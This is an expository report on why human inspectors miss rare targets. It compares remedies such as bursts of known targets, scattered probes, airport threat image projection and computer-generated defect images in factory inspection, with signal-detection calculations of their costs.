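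Vigilance researchers added "artificial signals" to long watches around 1960, and Wilkinson used them in an inspection task in 1964. It still matters whether people need feedback on these signals and how closely the signals must resemble real ones.

If planted defects help inspectors find real ones, they may do so by raising the rate of defects that inspectors expect. An inspector who cannot tell a planted crack from a real one before she answers has reason to lower her threshold for reporting a defect. If this is how planted defects work, she would need no feedback as long as she noticed them. But they would have to look real, because a crack she recognises as planted gives her no reason to treat other marks differently.

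Alternatively, probes may teach inspectors to search better. An inspector who learns immediately that she missed a crack, and sees where it was, may realize that she never checks the base of the jar. If probes work this way, feedback is essential, and the lesson might carry over to defects unlike any of the probes.

### Bursts of common targets

The only remedy that worked for Wolfe and others in 2007 was inserting known targets in concentrated bursts. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes the procedure. People practised on 300 simulated X-ray bags, half of which contained a weapon. They then searched 1,000 bags, 2% of which contained one, without feedback. At intervals the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 bags, half of them with a weapon, and gave feedback on these. With the bursts, people missed no larger a share of the weapons at 2% prevalence than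 at 50%.

*Curing the Prevalence Effect in Visual Search* (2010), a conference abstract from the same group, reports that the benefit of bursts depended on feedback. In the first experiment, bursts did not help. People became more willing to report a weapon during a burst but returned to their earlier caution just as quickly afterwards. In the second, people received feedback only during the bursts. They missed 21% of the rare weapons, compared with 45% without bursts and 18% when weapons were common.

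Caruso and colleagues explain this by proposing that people estimate prevalence from feedback. If they get feedback only during the bursts, they judge the whole task by the bursts and go on expecting weapons. This explanation combines the two mechanisms, since feedback works by changing what people expect. Some of the improvement may also have come from withholding feedback between bursts. If the people who missed 45% were getting feedback on every bag, that alone could have made them more cautious.

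People's sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same, so the bursts had lowered their threshold for reporting weapons without making them better at recognising them. Two later studies had better results with professionals. Chen and Howe report that bursts made cytologists and newly trained airport officers more willing to report a target, during and after the burst, and that d′ also rose.

Bursts add a lot of searching, however. In the 2007 experiment, people searched 400 extra bags, containing 200 weapons, to help them find the 20 weapons in the other 1,000. The effect also fades within a few dozen items, according to Chen and Howe. At the lens factory's target of five seconds per item, inspectors check 48 items in four minutes.

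### Probes scattered through the work

In 2026, Becker and colleagues tested whether single probes, spread through the task, would work as well as a burst. In their first experiment, 102 students searched displays of 12 shapes for a T among Ls. Each student did one block of 250 displays at 10% prevalence, without feedback, and another block with 50 extra displays added. For about half the students, the extra displays came as a burst in the middle, and half of these displays contained a T. For the others, the extra displays came at random moments and always contained a T. After each extra display, a message showed whether it had contained a T, and a red circle marked any T for three seconds.

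Both methods raised the hit rate on real targets by about the same amount. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition. The scattered probes raised the overall prevalence from 10% to 25%, and the burst raised it to about 17%.

The order of the two blocks was random, so about half the students did the block without extra displays second. If the benefit of probes lasts, some of it would have carried over into that block for these students, and the experiment would have understated the benefit.

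The probes in this experiment were identical to the real targets. A factory cannot count on such a match, because new kinds of faults may appear. In the second experiment, 160 students therefore looked for two different targets, a T among Ls and an O among Qs. Each target appeared in 10% of the 150 real displays. The 50 probes showed only one target, both equally often, or one four times as often as the other.

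The table shows how much the hit rate for a target improved, depending on that target's share of the probes. Improvement is measured in Cohen's d, the average gain divided by its spread among people. The middle column is calculated from the number of displays.

| Share of probes with this target | Its prevalence with probes included | Improvement in hit rate (d) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | −0.16 |
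| 20% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 32.5% | 0.82 |

Probes did not improve detection of the target that never appeared in them. The slight fall in detection could be chance. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that probes make people more careful in general, since a more careful search should find more of both letters. It fits the idea that people learn how common each target is. Adding 50 displays without an O makes Os rarer, so on that account people had no reason to look harder for them.

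The fourth experiment tested whether people needed the feedback. Eighty-one students did the version in which one target appeared in 80% of the probes. For 38 of them, the probes looked like any other display and no message followed. Across both groups, the hit rate for the frequently probed target rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The other target's rise, from 66.9% to 69.9%, was not statistically significant. The benefit of probes did not reliably differ between students with feedback and those without it.

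Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by changing people's beliefs about how common each target is. The experiment shows that probes can help without feedback, but it does not separate the effect of expectation from that of repetition. Seeing one T after another might make Ts easier to spot, whatever people expect.

They still recommend feedback, for two reasons. First, people miss about 30% of the probes when nobody points them out, and a missed probe cannot change what they expect. Second, the students with feedback had a higher overall hit rate, 75.1% against 68.0%. This second reason is weaker than it looks because those averages include the blocks without probes, in which neither group got feedback, and the gap did not reliably differ between the two kinds of block. The group with feedback may simply have contained better searchers.

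Feedback may also have extended the benefit of probes to the rarely probed target. Detection of that target improved among students who received feedback but not among the others. However, the improvement is statistically significant only in a one-tailed test, which assumes in advance that probes could not have made detection worse.

### Searching longer or looking in better places

Becker and colleagues changed their account of how probes work as they got more results. In the first experiment, students took 2.99 seconds to answer that there was no target in the block with extra displays, and 2.76 seconds in the other block. The researchers took this as a sign that probes raise the quitting threshold, so that people search longer before giving up. The second experiment showed a similar delay of 0.15 seconds, but the unprobed target did not benefit, as it should have if longer searching were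 the whole explanation.

The researchers proposed that probes also steer people's eyes towards anything that shares features with the probed target. In the third experiment they tracked the eyes of 32 students, doubled the number of shapes to 24 and again showed one target in 80% of the probes. The hit rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. This time students were no slower to answer "absent" with probes, and they looked at about the same number of shapes before answering (16.5 without probes and 16.8 with them).

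On displays without a target, students whose probes had mostly shown an O looked at the Qs first, and those whose probes had mostly shown a T looked at the Ls first. This preference lasted for about 12 looks and may have faded because students had fewer shapes of the favoured kind left to check.

Without probes, students never looked at 17.8% of the targets, and with probes that fell to 12.5%. The remaining misses, targets that students looked at but failed to report, went from about 14% to 12% of targets, a change that could be chance. So roughly 70% of the improvement came from students looking at targets they would otherwise have passed over.

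The delay returned in the fourth experiment, where students took 0.13 seconds longer to answer "absent" when there were probes. Becker and colleagues concluded that guidance was the main cause, but that probes may sometimes lengthen the search as well. They suggest that students in the third experiment may have tried especially hard because a camera was tracking their eyes, leaving less room for probes to prolong the search. That is possible, but students in the fourth experiment had almost the same hit rates, with half as many shapes to search, and they did slow down. The longer and more variable searches with 24 shapes, which the researchers also mention, are at least as likely to have hidden a small delay in the third experiment.

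Guidance seems the better explanation because it accounts for both the eye movements and the failure to transfer. It also suggests that a belt inspector whose probes all have cracks near the rim will look there first. If she stops when she feels she has looked long enough, she may never check the base.

### Better detection or more false alarms

Becker and colleagues also argue that probes make people better at telling targets from other shapes, because hits rose while false alarms did not. Overlooking fewer targets would produce that pattern. But false alarms were so rare in these experiments that a greater willingness to report targets could have gone unnoticed.

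In the fourth experiment the overall hit rate rose from 69% to 74%. Suppose a student raises false alarms on 1.1% of the displays without a target, the average in the first experiment, and changes only her threshold, lowering it until her hit rate rises by the same amount. By the formulas for d′ and c, her false-alarm rate would rise to 1.7%. A block had 120 real displays without a target, so she would raise less than one extra false alarm per block. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few false alarms to calculate d′ or c, and that harder searches would settle the matter better.

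Chen and Howe had already tried a harder search. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe wanted to know whether the second reader's time would be better spent on probes, which are images with a planted target. In their plan, each real image had one initial reader instead of two, and the effort saved went into reading probes, about five for every seven real images. This raised the prevalence of targets from 4% to 44%. They told their participants, mostly students, in advance about the planted targets and their purpose, because a hospital could not deceive its radiologists.

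In one experiment, people looked for a faint T against a noisy background. Inserting known targets, called probes, probably raised both hits (odds of 9 to 1) and false alarms (6 to 1). There was weak evidence that d′, a measure of how well people tell targets from background, was higher with probes than with two readers. A second experiment used fuzzy ovals that looked more like tumours and that people often confused with the background. Probes probably raised hits again, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and d′ did not improve. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial.

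Their result is weaker evidence against probes than it seems, because they compared probes with adding a second reader, itself a remedy, rather than with a single reader working without probes. In the plan with probes, a suspicious image that the first reviewer rejected also went to another reviewer, which gave false alarms an extra chance of getting through. Only 14 people in each experiment did the initial searching.

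Still, the contrast between the two experiments is plausible. When a defect is unmistakable to anyone who looks, like a crack halfway round a jar, probes can get an inspector to look without making her reject many good jars. When the difference between good and bad is a matter of degree, as with slightly dark glass, an inspector who expects more defects will also reject more good jars. The participants changed their criterion even though they knew what the planted targets were for, so probes, unlike false feedback, do not require deceiving inspectors.

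### Threat image projection

Airports have used probes for decades, in a technique known as threat image projection. *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996) describes trials that the US Department of Transportation was planning with a machine that detects explosives. Many countries now require the technique.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes two versions of threat image projection. In one, the software picks an X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb from a library, chooses a position and angle for it in the X-ray picture of a passenger's real bag, and merges the two. To look realistic, the merged item must have the colour and brightness that a real one would have, given its material and whatever overlaps it. The other version shows a ready-made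 picture of a whole bag with a threat inside. Someone can check every such picture beforehand, but this version works only where the officer cannot see the real bag and notice that the picture does not match it.

The officer should respond to a projected image of a gun as she would to a real gun. After she reports it, the machine shows that it was fictitious, and the system records her hit rate. Under European rules, many airports send officers whose hit rate falls below a minimum for more training, and those officers must pass a test before they screen again.

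In the United States, an officer who finds less than a set but secret percentage of the projected threats in a month may also have to retrain, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the Government Accountability Office.

A monthly score is an unreliable measure of an individual inspector. In the two-year airport study by Latscha and colleagues, each officer saw only about 18 fictitious threats a month. An officer who finds 85% of threats in the long run would score below 75% in about one month in eight by luck alone. Hofer and Schwaninger reached the same view in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005) and recommended pooling data until there is enough for a proper analysis.

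### Whether it catches real weapons

This shows that projection can measure officers' performance, but the evidence that it helps them find real weapons is much weaker. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* lists greater motivation and vigilance among the benefits, but QinetiQ has supported the British scheme for over 20 years, so it is not neutral.

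Becker and colleagues cite a comparison by Catchpole and others in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system relative to airports that did not. Officers at the adopting airports also found the work more engaging. Becker and colleagues do not say whether the detected threats were real weapons, undercover tests or more projected images. If they were projected images, the comparison shows only that officers improve at finding those. Airports that adopt a new system early may also differ in other ways, such as training.

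Officers who do well on projected threats also do well on a certification test. Riz à Porta and colleagues take this as support for using projection to compare officers, but projection could measure skill well without improving it. They also think projection scores overestimate how many real threats officers would find.

US records have not helped much. GAO found that some airports had failed to submit their results in every year from 2009 to 2014, because software was incompatible and results weren't uploaded automatically. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs the checkpoints, had not analysed the results nationally. GAO later noted that the agency issued new instructions on handling the data in October 2016. The results are also secret, so outside researchers can't easily check whether the programme works.

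Undercover tests would be a better measure, because the mock weapons are physically in the bags and officers do not know they are coming. An agency could randomly assign checkpoints different rates of projected threats for a year, then compare how often undercover testers got weapons through. The tests would have to be reliable and use weapons hidden in bags. In 2015 the Transportation Security Administration found that earlier results from one of its undercover programmes were unreliable and probably too favourable. In tests by the department's inspector general the same year, the testers hid the items on their bodies, where bag scans could not have revealed them.

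Projection may also raise expectations less than the laboratory probes did. Officers in the two-year study saw about four fictitious threats a week. If an officer checks 1,000 bags a week, the prevalence is 0.4%, far below the 25% in the first experiment by Becker and colleagues. The effect of such a low rate depends on how officers judge frequency. In *Airport Scanner*, detection rose with the logarithm of frequency, so going from almost no guns to 0.4% could help more than going from 10% to 25%. If officers instead judge by the last four dozen bags, they will usually remember no threat.

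### Probes that do not look real

Some officers say they can recognise projected threats because they look artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues first interviewed nine officers about what makes the images recognisable, then asked 51 others to rate 600 images from their own airport. These officers judged 34% of the images to be unrealistic. In 24% the threat was in an impossible position, as when a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lay at an odd angle to neatly packed belongings. In 26% the scene made no sense, as when a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would leave it.

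The officers in this study knew that every image was fictitious and could call up a red frame around the threat. At a checkpoint they would have only seconds and no such warning, so fewer than 34% of the images may look odd to them. On the other hand, few officers have seen a real bomb on the screen, so they may not notice when a projected one has the wrong colour.

Unrealistic images inflate the scores, since a gun on a purse is easier to find than one inside a packed suitcase. They may also teach officers to look for whatever the inserted images have in common, such as floating objects. Officers judged 65% of the images in trays of loose belongings unrealistic, compared with 8% for bags and suitcases. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend projecting more threats into bags, while keeping some in trays so that officers continue to check them.

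A factory can avoid much of this by using real defective items from its own line, but it may have only a few. An inspector who is shown five cracked jars an hour from the same set of 50 sees each jar about every ten hours and will come to recognize each one. She could then catch every probe and still miss new cracks. At the airport where Riz à Porta and colleagues worked, each threat picture appeared an average of about 376 times a year across all officers. Hofer and Schwaninger recommend a large library that represents the items officers are supposed to find. A factory with too few real defects might use generated ones.

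### Defects that no probe resembles

The failure to transfer is the most serious objection, because the defects that a factory most wants to catch may be the ones it has no sample of. In the 2007 experiments, according to Chen and Howe, a tool that appeared often helped people find a rarer tool, but a water bottle in 44% of the displays did not help them find a gun in 1%. (*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* counts frequent decoys among the remedies that failed altogether.)

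Probes of the same general kind as the real defects may still help. The guns and knives in the 2007 bursts differed from those in the ordinary bags, yet people still found more of the weapons in the ordinary bags. Two cracks in glass usually have features in common, unlike a T and an O. Becker and colleagues suggest that a varied mix of guns, knives and bombs might prepare people for weapons in general, but they stress that nobody has shown this.

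No one has ruled out that probes make people worse at finding other defects. In the second experiment, people were slightly worse at finding the unprobed letter. The difference could be chance, but with 67 people who each saw only 15 of these targets per block, the experiment was too small to detect a small loss. A cautious factory would vary the type and position of its probes and track complaints about defects that its probes leave out, since probe scores would not show that inspectors had begun to miss those.

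### What probes cost on the line

Scattered probes interrupt the work less than bursts, but they take time. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, one display in six was a probe, and the probes and their three-second messages lengthened the block by roughly a third. On a line where 1% of jars are cracked, raising the prevalence to 10%, as in the experiment's ordinary displays, would take about one probe for every ten jars.

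Projection adds no bags to the queue, although an officer who reports a fictitious gun still has to check the bag it appeared in. A factory could do the same where inspectors judge pictures on a screen. If inspectors handle the actual jars, every probe is a cracked jar the factory deliberately put on the belt, and the factory must recover any that the inspector misses. A hidden mark on each probe and a reader before the packing machine would catch them. The reader could also alert the inspector to a miss immediately, while there was still time to show her the crack.

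## Synthetic defect images in factory inspection

A factory with too few real defects to use as probes can use computer-generated images of defects instead. STAR, a European research project that ran from January 2021 to December 2023, used such images to train defect-detection software and to stop human reviewers from passing defects out of habit.

### Making the pictures

Philips, one of the industrial partners, supplied the pictures of shaver logos. Some logos were double prints, and others were interrupted prints, which have gaps. In the project's design, software passes or rejects the shavers it classifies with high confidence, and a person reviews the rest.

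In *Synthetic Data Augmentation Using GAN For Improved Automated Visual Inspection*, Rožanec, Zajec and colleagues (2022) used 3,518 pictures that people had sorted into good logos, double prints and interrupted prints. Sorting that many pictures takes about eight hours, or eight seconds each.

The team generated more pictures with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator classifies pictures as real or generated. Each round of training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes, and adjusts the discriminator so that it makes fewer. If training goes well, the generated logos come to have the same kinds of gaps and doubled edges as the real ones. Each new list of random numbers then gives a new picture.

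Training took nearly two hours per model. A larger GAN took about six times as long, and its pictures were no better. The team measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features of a set of generated pictures with those of real ones and is zero when they match. Pictures of interrupted prints scored best, at 30, while those of double prints scored 39 and those of good logos 41.

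Rožanec and colleagues then trained a classifier with and without the generated pictures. They scored it by the AUC, the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen defective logo a higher defect score than a randomly chosen good one. The table shows 1 − AUC, the share of such pairs ranked in the wrong order. To imitate a factory with fewer defects, they repeated the test after removing three-quarters of the defective pictures from the training set.

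| Training pictures | Pairs misranked, all real defects | Pairs misranked, a quarter of the real defects |
|---|---|---|
| Real pictures only | 1.06% | 1.65% |
| Real pictures, with defects copied at random | 0.90% | 1.50% |
| Real and GAN-generated pictures | 0.35% | 1.02% |

A classifier trained with a quarter of the real defects plus generated images did about as well as one trained with all the real defects and no generated images. The AUC does not depend on the cut-off for rejecting a logo, so the classifier had become better at distinguishing defective logos from good ones, not just more likely to reject logos.

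The classifier often confused good logos with interrupted prints. After looking at these pictures, the team suspected that people had mislabelled some of them, because an interrupted print can be hard to recognise.

### The review experiments

Rožanec and colleagues also mixed the generated pictures into manual review so that defects came up more often. They built a prototype to simulate this work. Each screen showed the logo under review, a hint about where a defect might be, and a good logo for reference, so reviewers did not have to remember what a good one looked like.

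The team compared three kinds of hint. Grad-CAM highlights the parts of a picture that contributed most to a classifier's decision. DRAEM, which learns from good pictures only, reconstructs the logo as it would look without a defect and marks where the two versions differ. It was a weaker detector than the trained classifiers, misranking about 14% of pairs, so its hints were probably less reliable. The third kind of hint was the labelled picture most similar in structure to the logo under review, shown with its label.

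The most similar labelled picture worked best. Reviewers took 30% longer on average, but the number of defects they failed to identify fell by more than 80%. Their precision, the share of rejected logos that really were defective, tripled. Their F1 score, which combines precision with the hit rate, doubled:

F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate)

These are large gains, but Rožanec and colleagues say only that "few people" took part. They had also built the parts of the system separately and had not deployed them in production. The reviewers' initial precision must have been low. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so if it tripled, at most a third of the logos they rejected at first were defective.

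It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from showing more defects. *Enhancing manual revision in manufacturing with AI-based defect hints* (Rožanec, Zajec and colleagues, 2022) tested hints and ways of correcting the imbalance between good and defective pictures, using two groups of people with different skills and education. The reported gains do not separate the effect of the hints from that of changing the proportion of defective pictures.

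This matters because precision depends on the proportion of items that are defective. In the earlier example of 10,000 items, the inspector with the midway threshold rejects 754 items, of which 93 (12%) are defective. Suppose the factory inserts 1,000 generated defects and she judges items as before. She rejects 933 of the inserted defects, so 1,026 of her 1,687 rejections (61%) are now correct, about five times her earlier precision. If the researchers counted inserted pictures, the higher proportion of defects could by itself explain a tripling of precision.

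Inserting defects could not by itself explain the fall in missed defects, because if reviewers had judged the pictures as before, they would only have missed more. They must have judged the pictures differently, perhaps because of the hints, the extra time they took or a belief that defects were common.

The hints probably account for much of the improvement. A reviewer who sees a similar logo and its label on the screen can compare that logo directly with the one under review, though she may also copy a wrong label. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) also found a benefit from showing people the reasons for a model's decision, using pictures of circuit boards from a Siemens factory in Switzerland.

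### How many defects to insert

Signal detection theory predicts the effect of rebalancing alone. The earlier inspector, with a d′ of 3 and the threshold that minimises errors, finds 49 of the 100 defects among 10,000 items. If the factory inserts 1,000 generated defects, 1,100 of the 11,000 pictures show a defect, for an apparent prevalence of 10%. If she cannot recognise the inserted pictures and adapts fully to the new mix, her threshold falls from 3.03 to 2.23. She then finds 78 of the 100 real defects, but her false alarms rise from 12 to about 127.

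| Inserted defects | Apparent prevalence | Real defects found, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 good items | Cost of a miss, in false alarms, that justifies this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 49 | 12 | 1 |
| 102 | 2% | 58 | 26 | 2 |
| 421 | 5% | 70 | 65 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 78 | 127 | 11 |
| 2,375 | 20% | 85 | 246 | 25 |
| 9,800 | 50% | 93 | 661 | 99 |

The last column comes from the formula for the best threshold when one type of error is worse than the other. The real stream has 99 good items for each defect, but after 1,000 insertions the inspector sees only 9 per defect. A threshold suited to that ratio is the best one for the real stream if a miss is 99/9, or 11, times as bad as a false alarm.

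If a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm, the factory should insert k − 1 synthetic defects for each real one. This rule holds for any d′ and any prevalence if the inspector tries to make as few errors as possible and adapts fully to the higher defect rate. The factory would need to estimate how many real defects to expect and account for the cost of the extra work.

As a factory inserts more synthetic defect images, inspection time and false alarms grow much faster than the number of extra defects found. With the first 102 insertions, the inspector finds nine more defects. Going from 2,375 insertions to 9,800, she finds only eight more and raises 415 more false alarms. At five seconds per picture, 1,000 insertions take 83 minutes and 9,800 take nearly 14 hours, about as long as inspecting the 10,000 real items. A factory therefore has little reason to aim for equal numbers of defective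 and defect-free pictures unless missing a defect is extremely expensive.

These figures all apply to a stream that contains every item. Manual review starts with a different prevalence because software has already dealt with the clear cases.

### Whether false alarms rise

False alarms did not measurably rise in the probe experiments by Becker and colleagues. A small rise could have gone unnoticed, but if people had fully adapted to the first experiment's increase in prevalence from 10% to 25%, the effect should have been visible. The hits and false alarms in those experiments imply a d′ of roughly 2.8, at which full adaptation should raise the false-alarm rate from 1.4% to 3.7%. The observed rate stayed below 2.2% in every condition.

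The students evidently did not lower their thresholds as far as the formula predicts. They found more targets mainly by overlooking fewer, which the formula does not take into account.

False alarms did rise in a task that required little searching. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran contests on a crowdsourcing app where 290 people judged whether white blood cells were cancerous. A third of the pictures were known cases, mixed in at random, and people learned the right answer after judging each one. In every group, 20% of the remaining pictures showed cancerous cells. The researchers varied only the share of known cases that were cancerous, which was 20% for some groups and 50% for others.

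When 20% of the known cases were cancerous, people missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the remaining pictures and raised false alarms on about 10% to 15% of the harmless ones. When half the known cases were cancerous, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer together.

This experiment isolates the effect of the mix better than the Philips one, because people got no hints. It does not isolate expectation completely, because prizes depended only on the known cases, so people had a reason to adapt to those even if they suspected that the other pictures were different. The known cases were also real pictures, so the experiment did not test whether generated ones would work as well.

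Logo inspection is probably more like the cell task than a search for letters. Each picture contains one logo, so reviewers have little to search, and the hard part is deciding whether a faint gap counts as an interruption. Rebalancing is therefore likely to cause more false alarms at Philips. If reviewers also had to search a whole shaver for scratches, inserted defects might help them look in the right places too.

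### Correcting judgements instead of changing the mix

Epping and colleagues also tried a remedy that leaves the mix alone. Some groups moved a slider to show how likely they thought it was that a cell was cancerous, instead of answering yes or no. The researchers then corrected these probabilities with the formula

ln[f/(1 − f)] = α ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

Here p is the person's estimate and f is the corrected estimate. The numbers α and β come from the known cases, where the researchers could compare the estimates with the truth. If people's estimates are consistently too low, for example, β is positive and raises them all.

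The researchers corrected each person's estimates, averaged those of nine people and then corrected the averages. With 20% of the known cases cancerous, this procedure missed about 9% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged about 3% of the harmless ones. A majority vote of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells. A neural network trained on the yes-or-no labels missed 24%, so software can learn to repeat the misses of the people who label its training pictures.

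Few factories could have nine people judge every shaver. For one person at a time, the correction raised misses to around 60% and lowered false alarms to about 3%. This is probably because the researchers counted a cell as cancerous if its probability of being cancerous was above 50%, a cut-off that makes sense only if misses and false alarms are equally bad. If a miss costs a factory k times as much as a false alarm, the factory should reject any item whose probability of being defective is above 1/(k + 1), which is about 8% when k is 11.

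In theory, this lower cut-off produces the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as inserting 1,000 defects into the 10,000-item stream, without adding 1,000 pictures to inspect. The factory would still need some known cases to correct the probability estimates. The lower cut-off also would not help an inspector who had stopped looking carefully, since she would give a low probability to a defect she never saw.

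### Predicting fatigue from known answers

Generated pictures can also show how accurately a reviewer is currently working. In STAR's labelling experiments, people became less accurate over time, which the researchers attributed to fatigue. *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (Rožanec, Montini and colleagues, 2023) reports that software can predict a person's later accuracy, but only if it has the right answers for some of the pictures. Nobody has these answers for new shavers straight from the line, but they are known for generated pictures because the factory decides beforehand what each one will show. The team hoped that software could eventually suggest a break or a different task when a reviewer became tired.

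A fall in accuracy may mean that reviewers have become more cautious about reporting defects, rather than tired. To help distinguish the two, a factory could include good logos among the inserted pictures and count false alarms as well as misses. If the generator can produce gaps of chosen sizes, the factory could also plot a psychometric curve for each reviewer, showing how the detection rate changes with gap size.

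A single reviewer's score would still be unreliable over short periods. At five seconds per picture, she sees 360 pictures in half an hour. With 1,000 insertions for every 10,000 real items, about 33 of those are known defects. If her true hit rate is 85%, her score will typically be about six percentage points too high or too low by chance, so a fall to 80% would not stand out. The earlier estimate called for about 900 defects from each half-hour, so confirming such a fall would take around 27 one-hour sessions instead of 250. The scores could therefore be used to evaluate a shift schedule, but they would come too late to show whether someone needs a break now.

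The insertions would also change the behaviour the factory wants to measure. A reviewer who sees more defects is likely to report a larger share of them, so her score would overstate how well she works when the insertions stop.

Pooling data from several workers might improve predictions. *Manufacturing workers fatigue* (2024), an exploratory study, tested whether fatigue models built from some workers' data apply to others. The models were accurate enough in several cases and less accurate in others, and the researchers linked some of the failures to workers' personal characteristics.

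*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) also considers a reviewer's workload when software decides which items to send them. But its reviewers are simulated, and their performance improves during a warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve as they handle more items. Real people rarely follow the typical curve closely, so a factory would have to test the method on its own reviewers before relying on it.

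### What newer generators can do

GANs need a fair number of examples, and images of rare defects are scarce. Diffusion models need fewer. In training, the software adds random noise to pictures and a neural network learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. A model already trained on a vast collection of ordinary pictures needs only a few pictures of a particular defect to learn what it looks like.

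Sapoutzoglou and colleagues adapted Stable Diffusion, a widely used image-generation model, to Philips shavers with just 50 real pictures of defects. Thirty showed interrupted prints, ten fingerprints and ten smudges. The researchers then generated 500 pictures of each defect. Along with each full picture, their version generates a separate image of the defect, which gives a map of its location. A factory could use this map to show a reviewer a defect she has just missed.

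The researchers then trained classifiers on 10 to 15 real pictures of each defect, plus generated ones. The better classifier named the right defect in 16 of 24 real test pictures when trained on 50 pictures per defect, and in 20 when trained on 500. This difference could easily be due to chance. Even the smallest training sets consisted mostly of generated pictures, so the test does not show how well the classifier would have done with real pictures alone.

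By 2026, researchers could also generate defect images without training a model. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Synthetic Defect Image Generation for Power Line Insulator Inspection*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image two real pictures of a damaged insulator and a written description, and asked it for a new picture that combined features of both. When they gave it only one picture, the results were too similar to the original. Adding a selection of the generated pictures to 104 real ones raised a classifier's F1 score from 0.615 to 0.739 on real test pictures. They estimate that this improvement would otherwise have taken four to five times as many real pictures.

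### Pictures that convince a reviewer

A synthetic image can be good enough to train software and still look wrong to a person. Rožanec and colleagues mention experiments with another GAN whose images were imperfect but seemed to keep some of the features a classifier needs. An inspector might recognise such an image as fake by its odd texture, much as some airport officers recognise projected threats, and seeing it would then do little to improve her inspection of real logos.

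The risk is greatest if every generated picture shows a defect, because any trace of the generator then marks the picture as defective. A factory could avoid this by also inserting generated pictures of good logos. These would add to the inspectors' work and slightly lower the proportion of defects. They would also have to be convincing, and Philips's GAN did worst on good logos.

The generated images also have to be labeled correctly. If a logo with a gap too faint to count is labeled defective, the software will tell a reviewer who correctly passes it that she missed a defect, and she will learn the wrong standard. Wang and Wang had a person check every generated picture and reject any that looked unrealistic or did not clearly show the intended damage. They also revised their instructions to the model to specify the size of the damage and rule out common mistakes.

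The generated pictures also need to vary, because reviewers may come to recognise near-identical ones. Wang and Wang measured the distance between each generated picture and the closest real one it was based on, then divided it by the typical distance between two real pictures. A ratio near 0 means the generated picture is almost a copy, and a ratio near 1 means it differs about as much as real pictures differ from one another.

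None of these measures shows whether an experienced inspector would mistake a generated picture for a real one. The obvious test is to mix real and generated pictures of defects and ask the factory's own inspectors to tell them apart. If they do clearly better than guessing, the generated pictures are not ready for manual review, however much they help the classifier.

Even perfect synthetic images would cover only the defects that someone thought to generate. The shavers that Sapoutzoglou and colleagues studied also had misplaced logos, but the researchers did not generate images of that defect. The probe experiments showed no benefit for targets that never appeared among the probes, so a reviewer who sees many generated smudges may be no better at noticing a misplaced logo.

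### Keeping the records straight

An inserted picture does not correspond to an actual shaver, so the inspector's verdict on it must not affect production. If the inspector in the example adapts fully to 1,000 insertions, she rejects 78 real defects, 127 good items and 779 inserted pictures. If the factory counted the inserted pictures as rejected products, it would record 984 rejects instead of 205, and staff might stop the printing machine to look for a fault that does not exist.

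The software should therefore mark each picture as generated when creating it, and hide the mark from the reviewer until she has answered. Wang and Wang store each picture with its type of damage, the real pictures used as examples, the version of the instructions and a batch number. With this record, a factory can use verdicts on generated pictures to score the reviewer and leave them out of its defect and scrap counts.

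The opposite mistake, marking a real defect as generated, would be more serious because the shaver would still go to a customer even if the reviewer correctly rejected it. The factory can guard against this by requiring a verdict on a real picture of every shaver before it leaves the line. It should also keep generated pictures out of the set it uses to test its classifier, as Sapoutzoglou and colleagues did, because a classifier that recognises generated defects may still miss real ones.

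## Whether automated inspection keeps people attentive

In many factories, a machine checks every item and sends only some to a human inspector. This can spare the inspector the monotonous part of the work or leave them supervising a machine that is nearly always right, depending largely on which items they receive.

### The mix that a reviewer sees

Suppose a machine inspects the earlier stream of 10,000 items, which has 100 defects, and flags 300 items, including 95 of the defects. For a reviewer who checks only the flagged items, the prevalence is 95 out of 300, or 32%. The other 9,700 items contain the 5 defects the machine missed, so anyone who rechecks them will meet an average of one defect in every 1,940 items.

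Another machine might pass or reject only the items it can classify with confidence and refer the rest. If it refers 4,000 items and 95 are defective, the reviewer sees a defect rate of only 2.4% and has 13 times as many items to check.

The table applies the formula for the best threshold to a person with a d′ of 3 who makes as few errors as possible and takes five seconds per item.

| What the person checks | Items | Defects | Prevalence | Defects she misses | Time |
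|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, with no machine | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 51 | 13.9 hours |
| The flagged items | 300 | 95 | 32% | 10 | 25 minutes |
| The least certain items | 4,000 | 95 | 2.4% | 38 | 5.6 hours |
| The items that the machine did not flag | 9,700 | 5 | 0.05% | 4 | 13.5 hours |

Someone reviewing the flagged items misses about a quarter as many defects as someone reviewing the uncertain ones, and takes less than a tenth of the time. Rechecking the unflagged items takes 13.5 hours and finds about one defect.

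These figures probably overestimate the reviewers' performance, because items that are hard for a machine to classify may be hard for people too. With a d′ of 2, the reviewer of flagged items would miss about 26 of the 95 defects and the reviewer of uncertain items about 76.

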